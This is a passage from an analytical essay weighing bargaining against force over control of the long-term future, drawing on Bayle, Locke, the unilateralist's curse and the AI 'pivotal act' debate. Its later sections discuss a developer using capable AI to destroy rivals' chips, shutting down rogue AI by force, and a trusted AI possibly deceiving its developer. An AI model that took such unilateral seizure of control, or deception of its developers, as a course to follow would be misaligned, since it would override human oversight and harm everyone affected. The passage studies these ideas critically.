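Someone else could still bargain for digital minds. Moorhouse and MacAskill are hopeful about this, because most people may care so little about how digital minds live that a minority could pay them to treat those minds much better. Whether the minority can afford this depends on the price. Suppose a settlement gives the minority 15 per cent of all resources and the majority 85 per cent. If treating digital minds well costs the majority 1 per cent of what they own, the minority can compensate them with less than 1 per cent of all resources. If it costs the majority 30 per cent, compensation would take about a quarter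 of all resources, which is more than the minority has.

Paying people to treat their victims better also gives them a reason to create more victims. A scheme that begins as a purchase can turn into extortion, and the group may find it hard to tell when this has happened.

To find out whether a deal has this flaw, the group can list everyone it would affect and check whether each of them could refuse or resist. For those who couldn't, the group should ask whether anyone with power would give something up to protect them. If no one would, the other side has no reason to treat them well.

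This may be the strongest moral argument for force, and the American Civil War shows that force can free enslaved people when their owners refuse to sell them. But victims who can't fight don't improve the odds of those who fight for them. If the group's chance of winning, p, is 0.13, it loses 87 per cent of the time, and then nobody can pay for the victims' protection. A group that keeps 15 per cent of all resources can at least buy some improvements.

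### Majorities that ban what a minority values

Under majority rule, the group could own most of the universe and still be unable to do anything good with it. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that voters might ban things that matter little to them but a great deal to a minority. Their example is MDMA and psychedelic drugs. Most rich countries ban their sale, although some people value them highly and they arguably do little harm to society.

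Suppose a hundred people vote on whether to ban ten of them from filling a distant galaxy with a strange kind of happy mind. Each of the ten values doing this at 50. The other ninety find it slightly distasteful, and each would give up 1 to avoid it. Allowing it would bring a gain of 500 and a loss of 90, but the ban passes by ninety votes to ten. If each of the ten could pay 18 to the others in exchange for lifting the ban, each of the ninety would receive 2, and everyone would be better off.

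Trade can fix some bad votes, as it did when British Protestants traded their support on other issues for action against slavery. It works less well if people vote to show which side they are on. Someone who votes against strange minds to prove his loyalty to his friends may not be willing to sell that vote.

If everyone else is content with the Milky Way, the group can hope for a b of almost 1. But a ban on the group's favourite use of the other galaxies could reduce b to almost 0, even if the group kept all of those galaxies. Before accepting any voting system, the group should find out what a hostile majority could forbid, and whether the group could veto the ban or pay for an exemption.

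An absolute right to use one's own galaxies however one likes would solve this problem, but it would make things worse for victims who have no say, because it would also protect somebody who wanted to fill a galaxy with suffering. A good settlement would have to ban cruel uses and allow merely strange ones, and people with different moral views will disagree about which uses are cruel.

### Goals that no deal can reconcile

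Moorhouse and MacAskill think that if people could prevent threats, trade and compromise would lead to a mostly-great future according to most of the kinds of moral view they consider. The exceptions are views with linear preferences, because two sides that each want as many resources as possible for incompatible purposes may have nothing to exchange.

The group can look for this problem by asking each side what it would do with ten times its resources, and whether it would accept a mixture of the two sides' goals. If each side would do ten times as much of what it already does and would reject every mixture, they can only divide the available resources. They may still share a weaker interest that both would spend resources on, but a good settlement would then depend on that interest alone.

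Two sides with irreconcilable goals can still avoid the destruction of a war by dividing everything between them, so such goals alone are not a reason to fight. But they leave the group with less to lose if a deal fails. The case for force is therefore strongest when neither side wants what the other can offer, nobody can enforce a division, the group is about to become weaker, and a war would destroy very little. Even then, fighting is worth only about 0.12 to a group that would rule perfectly.

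### Coercion that upholds a bargain

Fixing several of these failures takes a kind of force. A law against extortion depends on police who can stop an extortionist, and a contract is more reliable if somebody can make the parties keep it. Coercion of this kind makes compromise possible, unlike conquest, in which one side imposes its will without compromising.

Law enforcement and conquest can look alike to the people subjected to them. One way to distinguish them is to ask whether people would accept the rule if it bound everyone, including those who enforce it. Most people would accept a law against extortion, because they would lose the chance to threaten others but would be safer themselves. Conquest fails this test because conquerors would not agree to let their enemies conquer them.

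Extortionists might not agree to such a law, though. Moorhouse and MacAskill say it isn't obvious that every side would accept a legal system that reliably prevented destructive threats, or that the system would last. The law would also need an enforcer, and one strong enough to stop every side from cheating may be strong enough to take everything. Dividing the job between several enforcers would make a takeover harder, but they would need to police one another.

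Taxes are another example. If many people want the same moral public good, each would like the others to pay for it. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor at first hoped that voluntary contracts could solve this problem. In an assurance contract, people promise to pay only if enough others sign. If everyone has to sign, one stubborn or confused person can stop the project, but if the threshold is only 90 per cent, each person can hope to be among the 10 per cent who get the good without paying.

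Suppose a million people are considering a contract that takes effect if 900,000 of them sign, at which point each signatory pays $1. If each of the others signs with a probability of 90 per cent, the chance that any one person's signature decides whether the contract takes effect is about 1 in 750. But if she signs, there is about an even chance that she has to pay. Signing is therefore worth it to her only if she values the shared good at roughly $375 or more. Many projects that would benefit everyone are worth far less than that to each person.

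Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor also look at variations. A contract could pay signers a little if it fails, but people who expect it to succeed would still have a reason to stay out. In quadratic funding, a sponsor encourages donors by matching their gifts, but someone has to provide the sponsor's money. Economists have proved that certain kinds of one-round voluntary scheme cannot guarantee that everyone contributes. Schemes with several rounds might do better, but Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor have spent less time on those.

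Better technology could even make free-riding easier. If people can edit their own minds, someone could avoid paying for a shared good by making themselves stop caring about it before the organiser offers a contract. If everyone did this, nobody would fund it. For these reasons, Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor currently prefer to keep a government, or a fairly small number of governments, with the power to tax.

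Not everyone would accept every tax, because a minority may have to pay for things it doesn't care about while the things it values go unfunded. Some restrictions also protect people who can't take part in any agreement. Schmidt argues in *The Freedom of Future People* that liberals can justify limiting the freedom of people alive today, for example by restricting what they do to the climate, to secure the freedom of people in the future. He doesn't expect this to require excessive sacrifices, because much of what protects freedom now also protects it later.

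### Whether markets and democracy are enough

Goldstein and Salib argue in *Liberalism Forever* (2026) that markets under democratic government are the best way to run even a distant future with advanced AI and settlements across space. They check whether each standard argument for markets and democracy would still apply in that future. They compare people who predict disaster with Karl Marx, who correctly noticed that industry was pushing wages down and concentrating wealth, but did not foresee how liberal societies would respond.

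Giving people political power can solve the problem of broken promises, at least within a country. In a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, the rich offer to share their wealth when the poor are likely to revolt. The poor expect the rich to stop paying once the danger has passed, so they revolt anyway. Giving the poor the vote solves this, because voters then set the taxes and the rich can't easily take the vote away. Powell treats an earlier version of this model as an example of his own theory, with the poor as the side about to become weaker.

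But the rich share power in this model only because they fear a revolt. In a podcast interview about their Forethought paper, *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib discuss how loyal AI officials and soldiers could make autocracy more competitive. They argue in the paper that new weapons might also strengthen ordinary citizens, and that AI systems may have goals of their own and come into conflict with the ruler. These are reasons to doubt that a dictatorship would be permanent, but they don't guarantee that a ruler will keep promises. Elections within countries also don't solve this problem between countries, and a federation of worlds would face it whenever one member was about to outgrow the rest.

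Goldstein and Salib don't discuss extortion, but a change they predict could make it worse. They expect AI to make bargaining so easy that people can negotiate their way out of most conflicts, whoever starts with the legal rights. Those rights still determine who pays, however. If the law lets Alice mistreat animals, Bob has to pay her to stop, and easier bargaining would help her collect from everyone who feels as he does.

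Goldstein and Salib propose giving AI systems with their own goals legal rights and duties, and perhaps votes. Because anyone with enough computers could make millions of new voters, they suggest limiting the total share of votes that AI systems hold, or denying the vote to systems that only do what their owners want. The proposal would help a digital mind that wants something and can ask for it, but not a chicken or a mind designed to be content with servitude. The economic theory behind their case for markets measures welfare by what people prefer, and by that measure a contented servant is doing well.

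They rely on constitutional protections against oppressive majorities, such as the American Bill of Rights, which puts some matters beyond the reach of ordinary laws. These protections have helped religious and political minorities a great deal, but they work best for freedoms that somebody thought to protect in advance. For example, US federal law bans most psychedelic drugs despite the Bill of Rights. Similarly, people might not think to protect the freedom to fill a galaxy with an unfamiliar kind of mind.

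Goldstein and Salib reply to the worry about linear preferences. They say that even if two civilisations want the whole universe for different purposes, one can specialise in spacecraft and the other in computers, and each can use the other's inventions. Both would then reach more galaxies before the expansion of space puts those galaxies out of range. This is a good reason to cooperate, but it doesn't increase the group's share. The best feasible future would also have the best spacecraft and computers, so a group with 15 per cent of all resources still couldn't get b much above 0.15 this way.

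Goldstein and Salib also consider a small group with good morals that tries to seize power and end democracy. In their example, the attempt has a 20 per cent chance of success, and success would bring half of the possible value, so the attempt is worth 0.10. A liberal society is certain to achieve 0.45. They chose these numbers to illustrate how to compare strategies. The liberal society would still be the better choice if it achieved only 0.15, but not if it achieved 0.05, the lower end of MacAskill's estimate for the future as a whole. For the group with a tenth, a q of 0.5 makes fighting worth about 0.06, so war would be the better choice only if failures of bargaining reduced b below that.

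## Deciding whether to act on the belief that one is right

So far we have assumed that the group with a tenth of all power holds the correct moral view. Real people can't assume this about themselves. They can only act on the view they believe is correct, and the same is true of their opponents. If a rule allows people with the correct moral view to fight for it, everyone who thinks their own view is correct will use that rule.

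Europeans argued about a rule of this kind in the seventeenth century, when the disputed view was a religion and kings had the armies.

### A right that every church would claim

In October 1685 Louis XIV revoked the Edict of Nantes, which had protected Protestant worship in parts of France since 1598. His soldiers were already living in Protestant homes and mistreating the families until they converted. Catholic writers defended the policy with a parable from Luke's Gospel, in which a host tells his servant to compel people to come to a feast. Augustine had used the same parable more than twelve centuries earlier to justify force against a rival church in North Africa.

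Pierre Bayle, a French Protestant living in Rotterdam, replied in his *Philosophical Commentary* (1686). His main argument doesn't depend on which religion is true. If God had ordered the true church to use force, every church would think the order was addressed to it, because each believes it is the true one. Each would then rob and imprison the others wherever it was strong enough, and would say that acts that are crimes when others commit them are good works when it does. Bayle thought God would not give an order with such results. Answering "but we really are right" doesn't help, because every church says this with equal sincerity.

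Bayle also imagined Christian missionaries arriving in China. The emperor asks what they would do, once they had the power, to subjects who refused to convert. If they are honest, they must say they would use force. Bayle thought the emperor should expel them at once, even though he believed in Christianity himself. The group with a tenth of all power could expect similar treatment. If it plans to take everything as soon as it is strong enough, those who hold the other nine tenths have good reason to crush it now and little reason to trust it to keep a deal.

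Bayle went on to argue that people must follow their conscience even when it is mistaken, just as a child owes obedience to the man he sincerely takes to be his father. This caused him some trouble, since it seems to give a sincere persecutor a duty to persecute. Bayle more or less accepted this, but blamed the persecutor for having formed such a belief. So although he had a strong argument against adopting the rule, he had little to say to a fanatic who already followed it.

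In *A Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689), John Locke made a similar point with the example of two rival Christian churches in Constantinople. Each considers itself orthodox and the other heretical. Even if one of them had a right to take the other's property and freedom, nobody in the city could say which, and the Muslim authorities would laugh at both. Locke added that if the rulers of Geneva may suppress a religion they consider false, then by the same right a Catholic ruler may suppress Protestantism and a ruler in India may suppress Christianity.

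### Moderate force for the truth

Locke had also argued that force is useless in religion because it can't change what anyone believes. Jonas Proast, an Oxford chaplain, attacked this argument in 1690. He agreed that force can't directly make someone believe something, but thought it could work "indirectly and at a distance". In his view, most people pick up their religion from habit, prejudice or their neighbours, and never examine it. A moderate penalty, well short of death or ruin, might make them stop and consider arguments they would otherwise ignore. If the arguments for the true religion are good, some of those people will then come to believe it sincerely.

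This is a better case for coercion than the one Bayle faced. Modern versions include compulsory schooling, which also forces people to listen in the hope that they will come to believe true things for good reasons. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued in 1988 that Proast had defeated the main argument of Locke's *Letter*.

Locke replied to Proast in several hundred pages of further letters, and was still working on the last one when he died in 1704. In part, he argued that if the aim is to make people think, a ruler should punish thoughtless members of the official church as well as dissenters, but Proast wanted to punish only dissenters. Locke also argued that a ruler can't tell whether someone has thought hard enough, so in practice he will keep punishing people until they conform.

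Locke's more important reply to Proast is that a ruler can only act on what he believes to be true. Both men agreed that most of the world's rulers believed in false religions, so permitting rulers to use force for the true religion would mostly help to spread false ones.

The strength of Locke's argument depends partly on how common the correct view is. Suppose there are twenty countries, and only one has a ruler with the true religion. Each ruler punishes 100,000 dissenters, and a fifth of them convert to the ruler's religion. The true religion gains 20,000 followers in the one country, while 380,000 people in the other nineteen convert to a false one. If a tenth of those 380,000 held the true religion before, it loses 38,000 followers. But if fewer than one in nineteen did, the true religion gains more followers than it loses, because nearly all the other converts move from one false religion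 to another. Locke's argument is therefore weaker than it looks if the correct view is very rare. It gets stronger again once the calculation includes the suffering of everyone who is punished, and the chance that dissenters left in peace would have found the truth for themselves.

### Permission only for those who are right

Proast's answer to Locke is still the best one available. He would let rulers use force only for the true religion, not for whatever religion they believe in, so a ruler who persecutes for a false one breaks the rule. It seems unfair to blame a rule for what people do when they break it. Telling doctors to give patients the drug that will cure them is good advice, even though some doctors choose the wrong drug.

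Patients let doctors act on their own judgement because doctors are right fairly often and other people can check the results. Kings' judgements about religion met neither condition. If ten groups hold incompatible views and each is 90 per cent sure of its own, at most 10 per cent of them are right. One group could say that its evidence is better than everyone else's, but the other nine probably say so too. A group therefore needs some sign of being right that mistaken people don't also have, such as a record of persuading well-informed opponents who were free to say no.

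Some people have good reason to be confident. The enslaved people who rebelled in Haiti did not need to wonder whether slavery might be acceptable, and it would be absurd to tell them that slaveholders felt equally sure. But they were confident about one very simple claim. If a mostly-great future is a narrow target, a group that wants to reach it by force has to be right about population size, digital minds, the relative weight of good and bad, and much else. Proast's rule therefore works best for people who want to stop one obvious wrong, and it works less well the more they want to decide.

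A group that is sure to win needs less confidence than one might expect. Suppose its rule would be perfect if its view is correct and worthless if it isn't, and that a settlement would be worth b whoever is right. Fighting is then better when the group's confidence in its own view exceeds

b / (1 − d).

If d is 0.05, a group that can't lose does better by fighting than by accepting a settlement worth 0.5 if it is more than about 53 per cent confident that it is right. If the settlement is worth 0.9, it needs to be more than about 95 per cent confident. So doubt about being right doesn't by itself rule out force for such a group. But if the group has only a 13 per cent chance of winning, fighting is worth at most about 0.12, even if the group is certain that it is right.

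### When any one of several people can act

People can make things worse by acting on their own judgement even if they all want the same thing and none of them is biased. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider several people who could each take a step that would affect everyone, such as releasing a dangerous discovery. Each estimates the value of the step and acts if the estimate is positive. The estimates contain random errors, and the step is taken if even one person acts, so the outcome depends on whoever is most optimistic. This resembles an auction, where the winner is usually the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value.

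If N people each have a chance e of wrongly thinking that a harmful step is good, the chance that at least one of them takes it is

1 − (1 − e)^N.

Suppose the true value of the step is −1 and people's estimates of it have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly judging the step to be beneficial. The chance that at least one person acts is about 50 per cent with four people and 82 per cent with ten. Under the same assumptions, if ten groups could each start a war over the whole future, and the war would be a mistake, at least one would probably start it even though each group would probably judge it correctly.

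The people involved can do much better if they agree on who decides. These are the results for five people, on the same assumptions:

| Who decides | A harmful step (−1) goes ahead | A beneficial step (+1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five can act | 58% | Over 99% |
| One person, chosen in advance | 16% | 84% |
| A majority vote | 3% | 97% |

Bostrom and colleagues point out that even a silly rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, removes the bias towards acting. People who can't communicate can still correct for it by asking what the step is probably worth given that everyone else has decided against it. In one version of the model, someone in a group of two should act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and someone in a group of four only if it is above 1. A person can leave the decision to the others while still thinking they are wrong about the facts.

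The same bias can block good plans that need everyone's agreement. In a Norse myth that Bostrom and colleagues retell, the god Baldr can return from the dead only if everything weeps for him, but one giantess refuses, so he stays dead. A group that rejects a settlement because it is sure it is right may be making the same mistake as a group that starts a war.

Voting also has limits. The 3 per cent figure assumes that people's errors are independent. If all five learned the same prejudice as children, they will probably all vote the same way, and they learn little more from a vote than from one person's opinion. A vote among European governments in 1750 would have kept the slave trade. Bostrom and colleagues also note that a vote among people able to take a step may leave out those who thought it was a bad idea and never acquired the means, as well as the millions it would affect.

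Bostrom and colleagues also concede that history may not support them, since much of what people now regard as progress came from dissidents whom most of their contemporaries opposed. When Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, most others with access to them would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, such as Thomas Austin's release of a few rabbits in Australia in 1859. They also suggest that people in the past were too deferential for other reasons, so a bias towards acting alone could have done some good. An online reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, emphasizes their concession about history.

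Most successful dissidents published something, refused to obey or broke a taboo, and other people could then judge the results for themselves. If a dissident conquered the world, nobody could do that. So the record of dissidents is a good reason to protect people who disagree with the majority, but not to let one of them take charge.

### Seeking power for oneself

Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument against seeking power for oneself, in their essay for Forethought, compares two kinds of world.

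In one case, people with different starting points almost never come to agree. Someone seeking power starts with a billionth of all power, about eight times the average person's share. The future is on course to achieve a hundred-millionth of the value it would have if this person controlled everything. That fraction is ten times the person's share of power because they might influence some important decisions and make some good trades. If a lifetime of effort raises their power a hundredfold, the future will achieve a millionth of that value, a gain of just under one part in a million.

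In the other world, a fairly large share of humans, aliens and AI systems would converge on the same view under good conditions. Moorhouse and MacAskill suppose that humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving this century, and that the future would then achieve 10 per cent of its possible value. A person could gain one part in a million of the future's possible value here by raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000 (0.1 × 0.00001 = 0.000001), or by raising the value of the future after survival by slightly more than one part in a million. Moorhouse and MacAskill think a person who devotes their life to it can achieve more than that.

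They may be right, but they give no evidence for how much one life can achieve. If 10,000 people each raised the chance of survival by one in 100,000, together they would raise it by 10 percentage points, which would remove half of the assumed risk. That is optimistic but not absurd. A person also has to choose without knowing whether there will be convergence. Suppose power-seeking helps only without convergence and good works help only with it. Someone who gives convergence a 10 per cent chance should then seek power, unless good works would achieve more than nine times as much with convergence as power-seeking would without it.

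Moorhouse and MacAskill's exception for people who are already extremely powerful may apply to more people than it seems to. On their assumptions, a hundredfold increase in power brings a gain of nearly a thousand times the person's original share. A billionaire has about two millionths of the world's wealth. If power is proportional to wealth, the gain would be about one part in 500, which is 2,000 times the gain in the original example. Few billionaires become a hundred times richer, and they can also do far more good than other people by ordinary means. Still, the calculation is only a weak reason for them to refrain, and it is weaker for a group with a tenth of all power.

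MacAskill offers an argument for giving all important decisions to one person. When a future's value is the product of five independent factors, as in the earlier model, it averages only about 0.03. If a single ruler does equally well or badly on all five, the average rises to 1/6, or about 0.17, because high scores then occur together. Even if the ruler did 28 per cent worse on every factor, the average would still be slightly higher than with independent factors. MacAskill finds the argument intriguing but urges caution because centralised power has a terrible record. The argument also depends on assuming that someone who is right about digital minds will be equally right about everything else, and that many people sharing power would do no better than chance at getting several things right together.

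MacAskill's arguments on the other side apply however powerful a person is. People distrust anyone who gathers power to do good, because a selfish person would behave the same way. He also thinks people should often act as if they didn't know which side they were on, and would then want to increase the total rather than their own share of it. Someone's sincere belief that they would use power well is weak evidence that they would, because evolution may have favoured people who sincerely believed this while gaining power and then used it for themselves.

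MacAskill accepts some forms of influence. Abolitionists and campaigners for women's suffrage spent decades building influence, and he notes that well-meaning people sometimes trust bad actors too much. He prefers methods that work better for people who are right, such as arguing in public. Public argument avoids much of Bayle's problem, because everyone can be allowed to argue without the worst arguments winning as often as the best.

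### A coalition of democracies

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a strategy in which a coalition of democracies would get a clear lead in powerful AI. It would do this by securing its supply of computer chips, developing the technology quickly and keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use its lead to achieve military superiority, while offering the benefits of AI to any country that supported its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries accepted, the coalition's worst enemies would become isolated and would eventually be better off accepting the same offer than competing. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently ahead.

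Amodei starts from something close to premise 3. He writes that he sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy and peace, since it can help either side in a conflict. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude from the lack of such an advantage that a contest of force would probably end badly, whereas Amodei concludes that people who care about democracy have to make sure they are stronger. Both conclusions are reasonable, because a coalition that includes the United States and most other rich countries starts with far more than a tenth of all power.

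Bayle would ask what happens if everyone follows the same rule. The Chinese government could also decide that its system is the best one, try to get a lead in AI, and offer the benefits to countries that support it. Each side would then have to treat the other's progress as a danger. A supporter of Amodei's strategy can answer that democracies claim to have a way of correcting mistakes, rather than the correct moral view, because journalists can criticise the government and voters can throw it out. Being able to correct mistakes is a much better reason for confidence than a feeling of being right.

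There are other points in its favour. MacAskill thinks a single dominant power is reasonably likely to emerge in the decades after AI matches human abilities. If one does, democracies that hold back may leave that position to somebody else. He also suspects the world today is more democratic than one should expect if history ran again, which makes existing democracies worth protecting. The offer to share is also partly a real trade, since countries that join would get medicines and economic growth they want, and the coalition would get their support.

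But the countries that don't want to join would be choosing under the threat of a much stronger army, so the last part of the plan is closer to conquest than to trade. They might also attack before the coalition gets stronger. Suppose a rival expects the coalition's chance of winning a war to rise from 50 per cent to 90. On Powell's account of why bargaining fails, the rival would do better to attack first unless a war would destroy more than about 29 per cent of everything. A nuclear war might well destroy that much, which would give the coalition some protection, but it would be uncomfortable to rely on. The physicist Max Tegmark objected in 2024 that a race of this kind would probably have no human winner, because both sides would build systems that neither knew how to control.

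The coalition would also have to remain democratic. Voters can correct a government's mistakes only while the government needs them, and a government with loyal AI soldiers may not need them. Amodei discusses this risk in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He still wants democracies to have powerful AI for their defence and to keep advanced chips from China. But he would ban democratic governments from using AI for mass surveillance or propaganda against their own people, and he lists AI companies, including his own, among those who might misuse the power AI brings.

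These limits make the strategy easier to defend, since they would apply to the coalition as well as its enemies. It is less clear who would enforce them against a coalition with military superiority. If the coalition only wanted to be strong enough that nobody could conquer it, a rival could have the same aim without contradiction, but they can't both have a permanent lead.

### One decisive act by one developer

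Some people who worry about AI have made a more drastic proposal, that the first team to build a very capable AI should use it to stop all other such projects, for instance by destroying their computer chips. Supporters call this a pivotal act. They argue that very capable AI could kill everyone if its makers don't get it to share human values, and that even if the first team makes its AI safe, another project will eventually build an unsafe one unless the others are stopped. Unlike a war for a particular vision of the good, a pivotal act aims only to prevent what nearly everyone would consider a disaster.

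The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2022), in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, accepts that AI is this dangerous and that somebody would eventually build an unsafe system. He rejects the conclusion because a company that has such a system doesn't have to do everything itself. Well before it has one, the company will probably have developed other surprising abilities, which it can show to influential outsiders who didn't believe they were possible. Those outsiders can then help bring in regulation.

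He also thinks the plan would do harm long before anyone carried it out. A company that intends to sabotage its competitors has to hire people who can tolerate hostility toward the rest of the world. They will find it hard to work with other institutions, and as the company grows, they will start to suspect each other. If they get a powerful system, they will feel pressure to use it quickly. Employees leave and talk, so competitors will learn of the plan, fear for their own safety and take more risks to finish first.

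Critch wants humanity to be able to shut down out-of-control AI systems by force, for example with devices that disable electronics using an electromagnetic pulse, but he doesn't want AI developers to be the ones who plan to do it. An AI system that a developer trusts with such an attack might also be deceiving the developer.

In the comments on Critch's essay, one defender of pivotal acts replies that governments haven't banned research that makes viruses more dangerous, although scientists have demonstrated it, everyone understands what a plague is, and much less money is at stake than in AI. The commenter therefore doubts that demonstrations would work better for AI. The commenter also complains that Critch lists the problems with acting alone without comparing them to the difficulty of getting all the major governments to act together. The commenter thinks a single team is several orders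 of magnitude more likely to succeed, even counting how others would react to its plans. Critch answers that people who make this comparison keep focusing on the act and forgetting the years of preparation before it.

Another commenter asks what the team would do after destroying the chips, since every government would then be its enemy and could build new factories. To stop them, the team would need an AI that could defeat every army in the world, and would more or less have to become the world government. A system that could do all this safely might be no easier to build than one that people could trust with everything. The defender agrees that destroying the chips once would not be enough, and mentions propaganda or long-lasting tiny machines as other possibilities, without claiming that they are realistic.

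Critch's follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, suggests that many people and institutions could change humanity's course together through a series of smaller steps. He thinks this would take more coordination but involve less extreme risk. One example is a much more secure internet with a network of pulse devices that would shut down rogue AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose example of a pivotal act was to burn all the world's AI chips, replied by asking who would control the devices, how they would monitor every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused. Yudkowsky's point was that Critch's proposal sounds gentler only because it is vaguer. This is fair, since any process that reliably stopped dangerous AI would have to coerce somebody.

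Other commenters on Critch's follow-up worry about delay. One expects the world to have only a few years once somebody knows how to build such a system, and expects careful teams to be slower than careless ones already. Requiring more approvals from a careful team could then make its own project safer while increasing the risk to humanity. The commenter compares this to the early months of Covid, when American regulators held back tests that might have been faulty and the lack of tests did far more damage. They also object to making the subject taboo, because a team that has never discussed such a plan openly may rush into a bad one at the last minute. A critic of pivotal acts in the same discussion gives a planned one only about a 2 to 5 per cent chance of being the solution.

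Much of this disagreement depends on how likely disaster is if nobody tries anything drastic. Suppose a developer that plans a decisive act has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding, and that a failed attempt does no further harm. If humanity would otherwise have a 5 per cent chance of a good outcome, and the plan lowers this to 3 per cent by making the race worse, the overall chance still rises from 5 to about 13 per cent. If humanity would otherwise have an 80 per cent chance, and the plan lowers this to 70 per cent, the overall chance falls from 80 to 73 per cent.

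The developer also has to judge whether its own system is safe, as does every other developer. If five of them could each carry out the act, and each has an independent 16 per cent chance of wrongly thinking its system is safe enough, the chance that at least one goes ahead by mistake is 58 per cent. A defender could say, like Proast, that only a developer whose system really is safe should act. This reply is more promising here than it was for kings, because safety is partly a technical matter that outsiders can test. But if outsiders can test the system before the developer uses it, they can also help decide whether to use it. The developer has a good reason to go ahead without them only if there is no time to ask, or if it expects them to refuse and is sure they are wrong.
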